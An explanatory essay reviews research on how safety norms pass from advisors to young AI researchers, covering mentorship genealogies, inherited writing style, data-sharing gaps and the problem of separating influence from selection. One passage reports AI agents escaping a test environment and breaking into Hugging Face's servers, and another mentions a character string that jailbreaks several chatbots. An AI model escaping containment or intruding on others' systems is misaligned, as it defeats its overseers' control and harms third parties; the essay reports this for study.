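# How safety norms spread through young AI researchers and their advisors

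## What safety norms are and how researchers learn them

Safety norms in research are shared expectations about how scientists should keep their work from causing harm. Researchers approve of colleagues who meet these expectations and often sanction those who don't. In artificial intelligence (AI), the norms cover matters such as testing a model before release, reporting an incident or withholding a dangerous detail. Laws and company policies address some of the same matters, but newcomers learn much of what counts as careful work from their advisor (the professor, postdoctoral supervisor or program mentor responsible for them), and then from coworkers and employers. Sociologists, psychologists and students of cultural evolution have studied this kind of learning, mostly in fields older than AI. Very little of their evidence comes from measuring AI safety norms directly, so its relevance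 depends largely on how far findings about, say, biologists who share data also apply to people who test language models.

A first-year doctoral student who discovers that one odd string of characters makes chatbots from several companies give answers they were trained to refuse may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the flaw researchers consulted did not know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several times, researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues where to send a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often the answer was several places, each with its own form. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems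 let the reporter stay anonymous, and nine allow public disclosure. Many people simply post such tricks on social media, and Longpre and colleagues think they sometimes do so irresponsibly.

The student will probably do something easier, and ask the advisor or copy what a labmate did last year.

### Norms, attitudes, habits and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people's willingness to follow a social norm depends on expecting both that others follow it and that others think one ought to. A student who warns the companies before going public is following a norm if they do so because other researchers do and would disapprove of someone who didn't.

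A habit doesn't depend on what other people do. Everyone in a town may brush their teeth, but nobody would stop because the neighbors did. An attitude is a personal feeling for or against something. The student may feel that the companies deserve to be embarrassed publicly and still write to them privately. Whoever issues a written rule can change it, but nobody can change a norm so simply. People can even misjudge the norm they live under. In one study in the encyclopedia's review, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

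Rules and norms can differ, sometimes harming the people caught between them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. That fall OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", while the company was still writing its policies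 for an unprecedented investigation. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) notes that OpenAI has given no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be true, since a person can do what colleagues normally do and still break a policy. Either way, the next person to join that safety team will read the policy and hear what happened to three people who believed they were following the norm.

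It is unclear how long people keep a norm after they move on. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms through long contact with figures such as parents, until they conform without outside pressure. If so, students should keep their advisor's standards for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's review finds this theory too general, because people pick up new norms fairly easily when their position changes, for example from student to faculty member, and new norms can form quickly among strangers. Scholars use the term *imprinting* for a lasting effect of where or with whom someone trained. Establishing whether advisors have this effect requires measurement.

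### Why a survey answer is weak evidence of conduct

Much of the research on scientific norms uses questionnaires. *Why researchers cut corners* describes a typical one, in which respondents rated how often twenty statements *should* describe researchers in their field, from "never" to "always". These ratings describe an ideal, and *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's warning that "norms are, of course, not behavior".

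*Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* describes a large study in which researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health judged their typical colleague closer to secrecy and self-interest than to the official ideals of science. It also cites a meta-analysis in which over 14% of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by peers. Up to 72% said they had witnessed *questionable research practices*, such as selective reporting, which weaken research but fall short of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Newcomers also see this conduct and learn from it what other researchers actually do.

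Data sharing shows the gap between what researchers say and what they do best, because outsiders can check it. In the survey behind *Codifying Collegiality*, about 90% of life scientists said that they always submitted their data when a journal required it. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 clinical trials in three leading medical journals. Of these, 334 came with a statement that data would be shared, but the researchers found only 2 data sets publicly available on a journal's website. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak contacted authors who had promised in print to share their data. According to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, 93.1% of the authors they contacted, across 1,792 papers, refused or never answered.

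These figures are not strictly comparable, because a journal can check an upload when a paper comes in, trial researchers may have promised access later or by another route, and an email from a stranger is easy to ignore. Even so, a promise to share that almost nobody keeps is a clear case of *symbolic adoption*, in which people comply with a norm in form but leave their practice unchanged. The same caution applies to AI. If researchers say in a survey that companies should test models before release, their answers are evidence of an attitude and perhaps of a norm, but hardly evidence that companies do the testing.

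### Safety, disclosure and risk

An advisor might pass on at least three things to a student, and the student may learn one without the others. The first is a safety norm in the narrow sense, such as the expectation that people test a system before others use it. The second is a practice of disclosure, which covers telling others about data, methods, flaws or incidents, and deciding when to withhold dangerous details. The third is an attitude to risk, meaning how large a chance of harm a researcher will accept for the sake of a result. This attitude is a personal disposition and may owe more to temperament than to training. For example, a laboratory could publish all its code, test almost nothing and take large risks, and a student there might learn only the habit of publishing code.

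Disclosure needs particular care because researchers face two opposite expectations. One comes from a norm of science that the sociologist Robert Merton listed and scholars now call communalism. *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists* explains that under this norm, researchers openly share findings, data and materials, even with rivals. The other expectation is restraint, which requires them to hold some of this back. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Withholding the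 methods is a lapse by the standard of communalism alone, but a biosecurity researcher would probably call it good practice.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) try to explain why fields differ here. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders more if an easy fix exists and spreads quickly. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore tend to publish once the software's maker has had time to respond. Locks are harder to fix. When a 2003 paper showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings less security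 in AI than in software, and that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments from software too readily.

Their main example involves two master's students at Brown University. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language models for fear of misuse. The students rebuilt one and published it to show that an attacker could do the same and that holding back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticized the delay of several months, noting that software security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. The students weren't careless, since they were following a respectable norm from software security, but it was an open question whether that norm suited AI research.

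Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and set aside the common argument that someone else will soon publish anyway. The advice is sound but hard to follow alone, because a researcher who holds back while rivals publish gives up the credit and may not prevent any harm. Restraint therefore depends heavily on researchers expecting others to hold back too.

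A study showing that students share data when their advisors do would be evidence about openness, but it would not show that students learn to withhold hazardous information the same way. A strong commitment to openness might well make withholding harder.

### Channels of transmission

The usual terms for who learns from whom come from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who in 1981 modeled how ideas and skills pass between people. *Model 6*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, follows their scheme. *Vertical* transmission runs from parents to children or, in research, from advisor to student. *Oblique* transmission runs from other members of the older generation, such as a senior engineer or another professor. *Horizontal* transmission occurs within a generation, for instance within a *cohort*, the people who enter a field or program in the same period. A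 student has one or two advisors but many peers, and in the tutorial's simulations a favored trait spreads faster when each learner can copy more peers. How much an advisor can pass on presumably also depends on the *supervision load*, the number of trainees per senior person able to guide them.

Real generations overlap, as the tutorial acknowledges, which makes the scheme's categories less distinct. A colleague two years ahead of the student is partly a peer and partly an elder. The scheme also has no term for a student changing an advisor's mind.

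People can resemble each other without having influenced each other. *Influence* is a change in a person caused by contact with an advisor or coworker. *Selection* is similarity that arises because like-minded people choose, hire or keep each other. If everyone in a laboratory reports flaws promptly, the head of the laboratory may have taught them to, or careful students may have applied there because of its reputation and careless ones may have left. A dismissal can involve both processes, since it removes certain people from the group and teaches the rest something. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a field, because better teaching helps if influence is strong, but admissions, hiring and firing matter more if selection explains most of the similarity.

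### How AI researchers train now

The traditional route into research is a doctorate, which suits the vertical channel well because students spend several years under one or two professors. People also enter AI research through company residencies and short fellowships. Residencies place newcomers on an employer's projects for about a year under staff researchers. Fellowships pair them with a mentor for a few months, usually alongside a cohort of other fellows. Many people also learn on the job.

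The three researchers whom OpenAI fired show how varied these careers can be, though they aren't a representative sample. In the short biographies in their letter, they mention a doctorate only for Korbak, who wrote a thesis on training language models to behave as intended, then worked at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. Wang was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI security institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni helped start Apollo Research, an organization that studies misaligned AI, in 2023 and later joined OpenAI. It would be hard to name a single advisor for any of them, because managers, coworkers and the people who hired them at several organizations all had a chance to shape them.

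### What academic genealogies record

Research on the vertical channel relies heavily on academic genealogies, databases that trace *lineages*, or chains of advisors and students. One of the best known, the Mathematics Genealogy Project, covers mathematics and neighboring fields, including computer science. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, downloaded 196,667 of its entries, the earliest from 1574. Each entry gives only the person's institution, country and year of doctorate, their advisors, and often the title and subject of their thesis. The analysis covered 95,502 people who earned doctorates between the end of the Second World War and 2000. Most had no doctoral students on record, while one had 144. Anything passed down a lineage therefore passes through a minority of researchers, a few of whom reach far more students than the rest.

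The Academic Family Tree is broader. It began in neuroscience, and volunteers supply its contents. *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2021) extracted 743,176 mentoring relationships from it across 112 fields, including both doctoral and postdoctoral advisors, and linked many of the people to their publications. These records are better than inferring mentorship from joint papers, because mentoring can begin long before a first paper and may never lead to one. But Ke and colleagues caution that the people in the dataset may not represent academics in general. *Multi-Disciplinal, Large Scale Mentorship Dataset and Demographics* (Miura, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examined a later version with 876,304 researchers and found that it overrepresents neuroscience, American and British institutions, and people with far more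 publications and citations than average.

Neither the Mathematics Genealogy Project nor the Academic Family Tree records how anyone behaved. To study norms, a researcher has to combine the genealogy with other evidence of conduct, such as shared data or retracted papers, and the results are only as reliable as that evidence. For AI, the larger gap is industry. The Mathematics Genealogy Project is built around doctorates, and most of the relationships in the Academic Family Tree date from university study. A manager at OpenAI, a residency supervisor or a fellowship mentor will rarely appear in either one, so the genealogies are least informative about the people who now train many of the field's newcomers.

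## What students measurably inherit from their advisors

Researchers who study what students inherit from their advisors mostly measure things they can find in a database. The easiest outcome to count is how many students a person went on to advise, because academic genealogies already record it. Studying careers requires a second data set, studying topics and writing style requires a way to compare texts, and studying attitudes usually requires a survey.

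### Students who become advisors

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, asked whether mathematicians mentor the way their advisors did. They took the records of 114,666 people from the Mathematics Genealogy Project and looked at *fecundity*, the number of students a mentor trains over a career. Fecundity tracks success fairly well. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences had far more students than other mathematicians, and people who published more also had more students. The main analysis covers only the 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, because their records are the most reliable.

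The chance of ever advising anyone changed greatly with the world wars and later with research funding, so a mentor and a student might both have had many students just because they lived at a favorable time. To account for this, Malmgren and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial genealogies. Every mathematician kept their real graduation date and number of students, but a program randomly swapped students between mentors if the students had graduated in the same year. In a stricter version, the mentors also had to share a graduation year. The swaps break any link between a mentor's fecundity and a student's but preserve the historical changes in advising. The expected fecundity of a group of students is the average for the matching group in the artificial genealogies.

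Students whose mentors had fewer than three students in total went on to have 37% more students of their own than expected. Among students whose mentors had ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career had 29% more than expected, while those from the last third had 31% fewer.

The 37% result is the opposite of what we would expect if students simply copied their mentors, because students whose mentors trained few people would then have trained few themselves. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that these mentors may have given each student more attention or attracted people with more aptitude for mentoring. Prolific mentors may likewise have spent less effort on each student as they aged, or ambitious students may have sought them out early and less ambitious ones later. We can't tell from the genealogy which of these explanations is right.

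Larger and more recent data sets also show an advantage for students who arrive early in an advisor's career. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied 250,838 advisor-student pairs in the United States. Students of advisors within ten years of their own doctorate had 27.5% higher odds of a US faculty job than students of advisors more than twenty years past theirs. They also published more, but only by about 6% of their field's average output. In most fields, however, students of older advisors were more likely to go on working with the advisor's collaborators after graduating, without the advisor. *Sibling Rivalry in Ivory Tower*, a conference paper on over one million US doctorates, reports that later students of the same advisor did worse than earlier ones, even though advisors invested comparable resources in all of them. This counts against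 the idea that older advisors simply put less effort into their students.

Having more than one advisor also seems to help. Wuestman and colleagues found in data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project that each additional advisor lowered the odds of never advising anyone by about 28% and raised the expected number of students by about 29%. They acknowledge that skilled students may attract more advisors. The number of advisors further back in the lineage mattered much less. Students of prolific advisors tended to have slightly more students if they had any, but they were slightly more likely to have none, possibly because they competed for the same posts. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025) similarly found that students from larger groups left academia more often.

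### Research topics and early careers

Students usually begin with a topic close to their advisor's, and senior academics often tell them to move away from it to prove their independence. Ding, Liu and colleagues tested this advice in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*. They followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained under 5,632 advisors at US universities between 1985 and 2009 and later ran their own laboratories, tracking each for the first ten years of independence. Scientists whose research overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win an R01, a major research grant from the National Institutes of Health. They also tended to publish more papers and receive more citations.

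Staying close to an advisor could plausibly help or hurt a student. The student can absorb *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that nobody writes down, and may benefit from the advisor's reputation, but may also look unoriginal or compete with the advisor for the same grants. Ding and colleagues compared fields of different maturity and advisors of different status, and concluded that tacit knowledge was the main reason for the benefit. This is probably their most relevant finding for safety norms, since a laboratory's tacit knowledge presumably includes how carefully people check their work. However, their sample contains only trainees who became faculty, so it cannot show how many others stayed close to their advisor and never got a post.

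Staying very close to an advisor's topics seems to hurt students in the long run. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined over 500,000 advisor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Among people with long careers, those who moved a moderate distance from their advisor's topics received more citations than those who stayed very near or went very far. The most successful students often started in an area that was a sideline for the advisor and then developed topics of their own.

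Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, followed 3,401 computer scientists who kept publishing for at least five years after their doctorate, and found that 57% stopped writing papers with their advisor almost immediately. Those who stopped were cited more than those who kept collaborating. But they had already written a larger share of their papers without the advisor as students, so they may have been more independent to begin with.

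How far a student should move from their advisor's work also depends on how fast the field is changing. Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, compared the dissertations of 78,102 US doctoral students with the earlier publications of their 17,010 mentors, using software that estimates how far apart two texts are in meaning. On average, students whose dissertations were further from their mentor's work published less and left research slightly sooner. Those who stayed in research covered a wider range of topics for the rest of their careers. In fields where topics change quickly, however, students with more distant topics stayed in research longer, and mentors who allowed such topics trained more students who became mentors themselves.

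AI is almost certainly a field of this kind, although Woo and Shibayama do not single it out. If the pattern holds in AI, the students most likely to stay and train others will be those who moved away from what their advisor knew best. They might keep a general habit of double-checking results, but probably not a precaution that makes sense for only one type of system.

### Weaker effects in elite economics programs

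All of these comparisons could be skewed by good students choosing good advisors. Angrist and Diederichs (2025) addressed this problem in *Dissertation Paths*, using data on roughly 8,000 people who earned economics-related doctorates at eight elite US universities. When they compared individual students, advisors seemed to matter a great deal. Graduates published an average of 1.51 papers in well-cited journals in the six years after their doctorate, and they published 0.43 more for each additional such paper that their advisors' past students had averaged. Graduates who cited an advisor's work in their thesis, a sign of shared interests, published 16% more than those who didn't, but writing papers with the advisor made no difference.

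Angrist and Diederichs then compared whole schools over time. Suppose the best students at Princeton seek out one famous professor who teaches them nothing useful. The professor's students will outperform their classmates, but the Princeton cohort's average will be the same as it would have been without the professor. If the professor does improve students, the school's average should rise when the professor arrives and fall when the professor leaves.

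Measured this way, most effects became weak or too imprecise to interpret. Only the advisors' own research output still clearly predicted how much students published. When an advisor with an outstanding record of successful students moved to another school, the new school's graduates published little more than earlier graduates had. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that successful advisors may attract students who would have succeeded anyway.

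This is better causal evidence than the comparisons of individual students, but it does not show that advisors have no effect. The estimate for past students' success stayed positive, with a wide margin of error, and one professor has only a limited effect on a school's average. The environment may matter too. According to *Birth of prominent scientists*, researchers who began by publishing with a highly productive scientist were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves, but starting out with a member of a highly productive group helped almost as much.

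Publication counts are also a poor guide to what else an advisor passes on, because an advisor could strongly influence how students work without helping them publish more papers.

### Habits of research and writing

Scientists tend to resemble their advisors in how readily they move between fields. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of fields a scientist has covered, *F*, grows with the number of papers, *N*, roughly as *F* ∼ *N*<sup>β</sup>. A higher β means more movement between fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, so ten times as many papers meant less than twice as many fields.

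Among 87,840 scientists with a recorded advisor, students tended to resemble their advisors in whether they were generalists or specialists. The resemblance was weaker for an advisor's later students and for pairs further apart in career age. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that supervisors influence their students less as they advance in their careers. Some of the resemblance may also arise because students who prefer broad research choose advisors who do too.

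Few people choose an advisor for their prose, so writing style is a useful test of what students inherit. Manzo (2026), in *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy*, matched the Mathematics Genealogy Project to the preprint server arXiv and collected abstracts from single-author papers by 5,803 people. All the papers date from before 2024, to limit the effect of chatbots on writing style. A language model tuned to recognize authors turned each person's abstracts into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how differently two people write. Manzo then replaced one member of each academically related pair with a random author from the same field and measured again.

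The table shows how much closer the real pairs were than the random ones. The main model is not public, so Manzo repeated the test with two open models, LUAR and StyleDistance. StyleDistance is designed to respond to style and ignore content.

| Relationship | Pairs | Main model | LUAR | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor and student | 2,501 | 39.9% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Students of one advisor, same institution | 6,038 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
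| Students of one advisor, different institutions | 8,360 | 30.4% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Same institution only | 57,250 | 3.2% | −1.0% | −0.6% |

The open models give much smaller percentages, partly because each model spreads authors out differently. Manzo therefore also used a scale on which a random author in the same field scores 0% and a second batch of the same person's writing scores 100%. On this scale an advisor scores 62% under the main model and 63% under StyleDistance. (LUAR does not produce the figures that the calculation needs.)

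Students of the same advisor wrote noticeably alike even when they earned their doctorates at different institutions and may never have met. People who shared only an institution wrote barely more alike than strangers under the main model, and no more alike under the open models. The resemblance between academic relatives was strong enough to cause errors in software that identifies authors. When Manzo's system attributed a paper to the wrong person, it picked an advisor, a student or another academic relative of the true author 11 times as often as chance would predict.

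Some of the resemblance has causes other than mentoring. Manzo compared 2,712 unrelated pairs who shared a field and a surname, as a rough stand-in for a shared linguistic background, and found they were 18.1% closer than random pairs. Advisors and students often share a first language, and Manzo cannot separate that effect from mentoring. Subject matter also contributes, since advisors and students in the same field were 43.2% closer than chance, compared with 26.7% for those who wrote in different fields. But shared vocabulary alone does not easily explain the resemblance across fields.

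The resemblance fades a little over time. For 1,286 students, Manzo compared the earlier and later halves of their papers and found that the distance from the advisor had grown by 7.1%. Manzo argues that this refutes the idea that students choose advisors who already write as they do. That claim is too strong, because students who started out similar for any reason could also drift away, and Manzo has no writing samples from before they met their advisors. Even in the later papers, the average distance from the advisor was 0.056, compared with about 0.08 between random authors in the same field, so most of the resemblance lasted, as one would expect from imprinting.

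Mathematicians make up 71% of the authors in this sample and computer scientists only 8%, so it contains few AI researchers. The abstracts are also short and formulaic, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

### From habits to norms

Attitudes to risk are closer to the subject of safety. In *Risk in science*, Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026) combined a survey with publication records to see whether supervisors in the Swedish life sciences pass on their willingness to take risks. According to a news report, *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'*, 1,223 doctoral students at seven universities answered questions such as how likely they were to join a safe project. Their appetite for risk resembled their supervisor's, and the resemblance persisted after they left the laboratory. The risk studied, though, is that a project will fail and produce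 nothing worth publishing, and someone willing to take that risk may still be very careful about hurting people.

Data sharing is even closer to a safety norm because many researchers expect it of one another, though it calls for openness rather than restraint. Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors’ role modeling of open science practices*, found that doctoral candidates had about twice the odds of sharing data if their supervisor had shared data.

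Writing style, by contrast, is only a habit, and nobody disapproves of a student for writing less like the advisor. Most advisors surely never intend to pass on their turns of phrase, even if they correct drafts. So students evidently pick up lasting habits from an advisor without anyone setting out to teach them, and they could presumably pick up careless habits the same way as careful ones.

It is much less clear that safety norms pass from advisor to student as easily as writing habits. Students see their advisor's writing constantly, in drafts, papers and emails. They may see the advisor decide whether a model needs more testing only a few times, and may never see the advisor report an incident, so they have far less to imitate. Safety norms also depend on what other people expect and will tolerate, which a comparison of two people's work cannot detect. Researchers could test for inherited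 norms more directly by comparing how advisors and their former students test models or handle the flaws they find, and by asking both what they think their colleagues expect of them.

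## Telling an advisor's influence from a student's choice of advisor

The doubled odds of data sharing that Haven and colleagues found could appear even if supervisors taught their students nothing, although the result looks like evidence that supervisors teach by example.

Suppose 200 students are starting doctorates in machine learning. Half are careful and will always test a model before releasing it, and half are careless and never will, whoever supervises them. Safety-minded advisors have room for 100 students, and indifferent advisors have room for the other 100. The careful students tend to prefer safety-minded advisors, so 70 of them choose one, along with 30 of the careless students. The rest have indifferent advisors.

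| Advisor | Students who test | Students who don't | Share who test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Indifferent | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A researcher who surveys these people five years later will find that students of safety-minded advisors are 40 percentage points more likely to test their models than other advisors' students. Their odds of testing are 5.4 times as high, although no advisor changed anyone. Much milder sorting, with 59 of the careful students and 41 of the careless ones choosing safety-minded advisors, would still double the odds, as in the data-sharing study. A funder who mistook the gap for influence might pay those advisors to take more students, but the number of careful researchers would still be 100.

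Sorting continues after a student joins a laboratory. Physics Today's *PhD student–adviser pairing is critical* (2020) reports that there are no reliable statistics on how many doctoral students switch groups, but several physics professors guessed 10–20%. If 15 of the careless students got tired of their safety-minded advisors and moved to indifferent ones, the gap in the example would widen from 40 points to 56. Advisors also select students. One MIT physicist in the article relies heavily on current students and postdocs to judge whether a recruit would fit in.

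Advisors and students also share surroundings, which can make them behave alike without either influencing the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a separate problem from the tendency of similar people to pair up. If a professor's whole group rents computing power from a company whose contract requires testing, the professor and the students will all test their models because of the contract.

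### Why measuring more does not settle it

Recording how students behave before and after they meet their advisor isn't enough to tell the advisor's influence from the student's choice of advisor. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They write about friends, but their argument also applies to advisors.

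Suppose a lasting trait that nobody recorded, such as caution, affects both whom people work with and how they behave. What an advisor did last year is a clue to how cautious the advisor is. Because cautious people tend to pair up, it is also a clue to how cautious the student is, and so to what the student will do next. The advisor's past conduct therefore predicts the student's future conduct even if neither has any effect on the other. Taking the student's own past conduct into account doesn't fix this, because past conduct is only a rough guide to caution. For example, a first-year student who has never had a model to release has had no chance to show how carefully they would release one.

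Collecting more background information helps only if it covers the right traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a sophisticated study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The study matched users on 46 characteristics, but any other trait that affected both their friendships and their interest in the service could still have looked like influence.

Another tempting argument is that influence should run in one direction. If advisors shape students and not the reverse, then an advisor's earlier behavior should predict the student's later behavior better than the student's predicts the advisor's. The social scientists Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler argued along these lines about obesity, using pairs in which one person named the other as a friend but the other did not name them back. Shalizi and Thomas tested the reasoning in a simulated network where nobody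 influenced anybody. They gave each person a random trait between 0 and 1 and set the chance of a potential friendship between persons *i* and *j* at

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>3|*X*<sub>i</sub> − *X*<sub>j</sub>|</sup>),

where *X* is the trait. Two people with the same trait had a 50% chance, and two at opposite extremes had about 5%. The trait also drove each person's behavior over time. Friends' earlier behavior still predicted a person's later behavior, and it did so unequally in the two directions. This can happen when the people who get named as friends differ systematically in the trait from the people who name them, and the trait affects behavior differently at different levels. Advisors are older, more established and survivors of a long competition for jobs, so they surely differ systematically from their students.

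According to Shalizi and Thomas, a researcher can separate influence from selection by recording either everything about a person that affects the behavior in question or everything that affects who pairs with whom. It seems hopeless to record everything that makes a person cautious, but the reasons students choose an advisor are easier to record, because there may be only a few and students can often say what they were.

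### Choosing an advisor for the science

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, built a study on this possibility. They call a match *partially deliberate* when two people pair up because of a few attributes that matter for the relationship, and are then exposed to each other's other attributes too. For example, someone who rents a room because it is cheap and close to work may pick up a flatmate's taste in music, even though music played no part in choosing the room.

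Liu and colleagues studied 489 elite life scientists and their 333 postdoctoral advisors. They wanted to know whether scientists who trained with an advisor who patented discoveries became more likely to patent their own. They expected to see this with postdoctoral advisors but not with doctoral ones. A doctoral student is mostly learning to do experiments and finish a thesis. Postdocs will soon be running a laboratory, so they have reason to watch how their advisor runs one, including how the advisor deals with companies and patent lawyers. Many people in AI never do a postdoc. If this reasoning is right, it may be best to study whoever they worked for just before they began leading projects.

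The argument depends on young scientists not choosing an advisor because of the advisor's patents. Liu and colleagues checked this in 62 oral histories, in which scientists described their careers at length. None of the scientists said they chose an advisor for his or her commercial activity. If one scientist in twenty had chosen that way and said so, the chance of finding no such case among 62 would be about 4%. But these were successful people looking back, and they may prefer to remember choosing an advisor for the science.

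Next, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model of which measurable characteristics predicted who ended up with whom. Scientific focus and geography were the strongest predictors. The model also gives each scientist's probability of ending up with a patenting advisor, given these characteristics. Liu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate *inverse probability weights*. Each scientist counts in proportion to one divided by the probability of the kind of advisor they actually got, so those in unlikely pairings count for more.

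Suppose a questionnaire had identified the careful students among the 200 before they enrolled. A careful student had a 70% chance of joining a safety-minded advisor, so each of the 70 who did gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and together they count as 100 people. A careless student had a 30% chance, so each of the 30 who joined these advisors gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and together they also count as 100 people. After weighting, half the students of safety-minded advisors are careful. The same is true of the indifferent advisors' students, so the false effect disappears.

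Without the questionnaire, each of the 200 students would seem to have had a 50% chance of either kind of advisor. Every weight would then be 2, and weighting would leave the 40-point gap unchanged. Weighting can only remove selection on factors that were recorded, so the study relies heavily on the oral histories as evidence that the model includes every important reason for choosing an advisor.

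Before weighting, scientists with a patenting advisor had a 69% higher *hazard* of patenting for the first time. The hazard is the rate at which people who have never patented do so in a given period. After weighting, the hazard was about 135% higher. (The coefficient, 0.854, is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and *e*<sup>0.854</sup> ≈ 2.35.)

Suppose that, among scientists with a non-patenting advisor, 2% of those who have not yet patented file a first patent each year. After ten years, about 18% of the group would have patented. Among scientists with a patenting advisor, the figure would be about 29% using the unweighted estimate and 38% using the weighted one. Most scientists in either group would still not have patented.

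Weighting made the effect larger, which is a little surprising. If scientists with commercial leanings had been seeking out patenting advisors, and the data had captured those leanings, weighting should have made the effect smaller. Since the weights count unlikely pairings more heavily, the increase suggests that advisors had the most effect on scientists who were unlikely to work with them.

Scientists who changed fields for their postdoc fit this description, and they did seem more open to influence. Most people choose an advisor close to their own topic, so a field-changer's pairing is unlikely almost by definition. Field-changers also have no old colleagues in the new field and no settled views about what people there do, so they rely mainly on their advisor to introduce them to its people and practices. Someone who stays in the same field has already seen several senior scientists deal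 with patents, or refuse to. AI attracts many people from physics, mathematics and other fields. By the same reasoning, a first advisor, whether careful or careless, should be able to shape them more easily than people who have studied machine learning since they were undergraduates.

The increase could also be due to heavy weights, which make estimates unstable. A scientist who had a 2% chance of joining a patenting advisor, and did, counts as 50 people. A few such scientists can change the result a lot, so the finding that the effect persisted after adjusting for measured selection is more reliable than the exact figure of 135%.

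Having a patenting advisor made no difference to how many papers scientists published. If patenting advisors had simply attracted more talented or energetic people, those people should have published more as well.

Roche (2023), in *Academic Entrepreneurship*, found a different result for professors who became entrepreneurs. In records from an elite US research university between 2001 and 2017, including its computer scientists, doctoral students of entrepreneurial professors published substantially less, both early on and in the long run. They were also less likely to become professors and more likely to join consulting firms. Roche considered whether different kinds of students had joined these professors and concluded that a change in the training itself was the likelier cause. Both results can be right, because a company takes far more of a professor's time than a patent does. An advisor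 may influence students a good deal by being absent, and resemblance between advisor and student would be a poor measure of that influence.

### What could still be wrong

Liu and colleagues also used *instrumental variables*, which, unlike weighting, can account for unrecorded traits. An instrument is something that makes people more likely to train with one kind of advisor and has no other connection to the outcome. For example, if most people wanted a postdoc near where they finished their doctorate, and some cities happened to have more patenting laboratories than others, people in those cities would train with patenting advisors more often for reasons unrelated to their own ambitions. A researcher could then check whether they also patented more often. Liu and colleagues' instrumental-variable analysis also supported the conclusion that advisors influence patenting.

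No test can prove that an instrument has no other connection to the outcome. A city with many patenting laboratories probably has many biotechnology companies too, and these could encourage young scientists to patent regardless of their advisor. A researcher who used location as an instrument would have to argue that such effects are small, and someone who knew the industry well might disagree.

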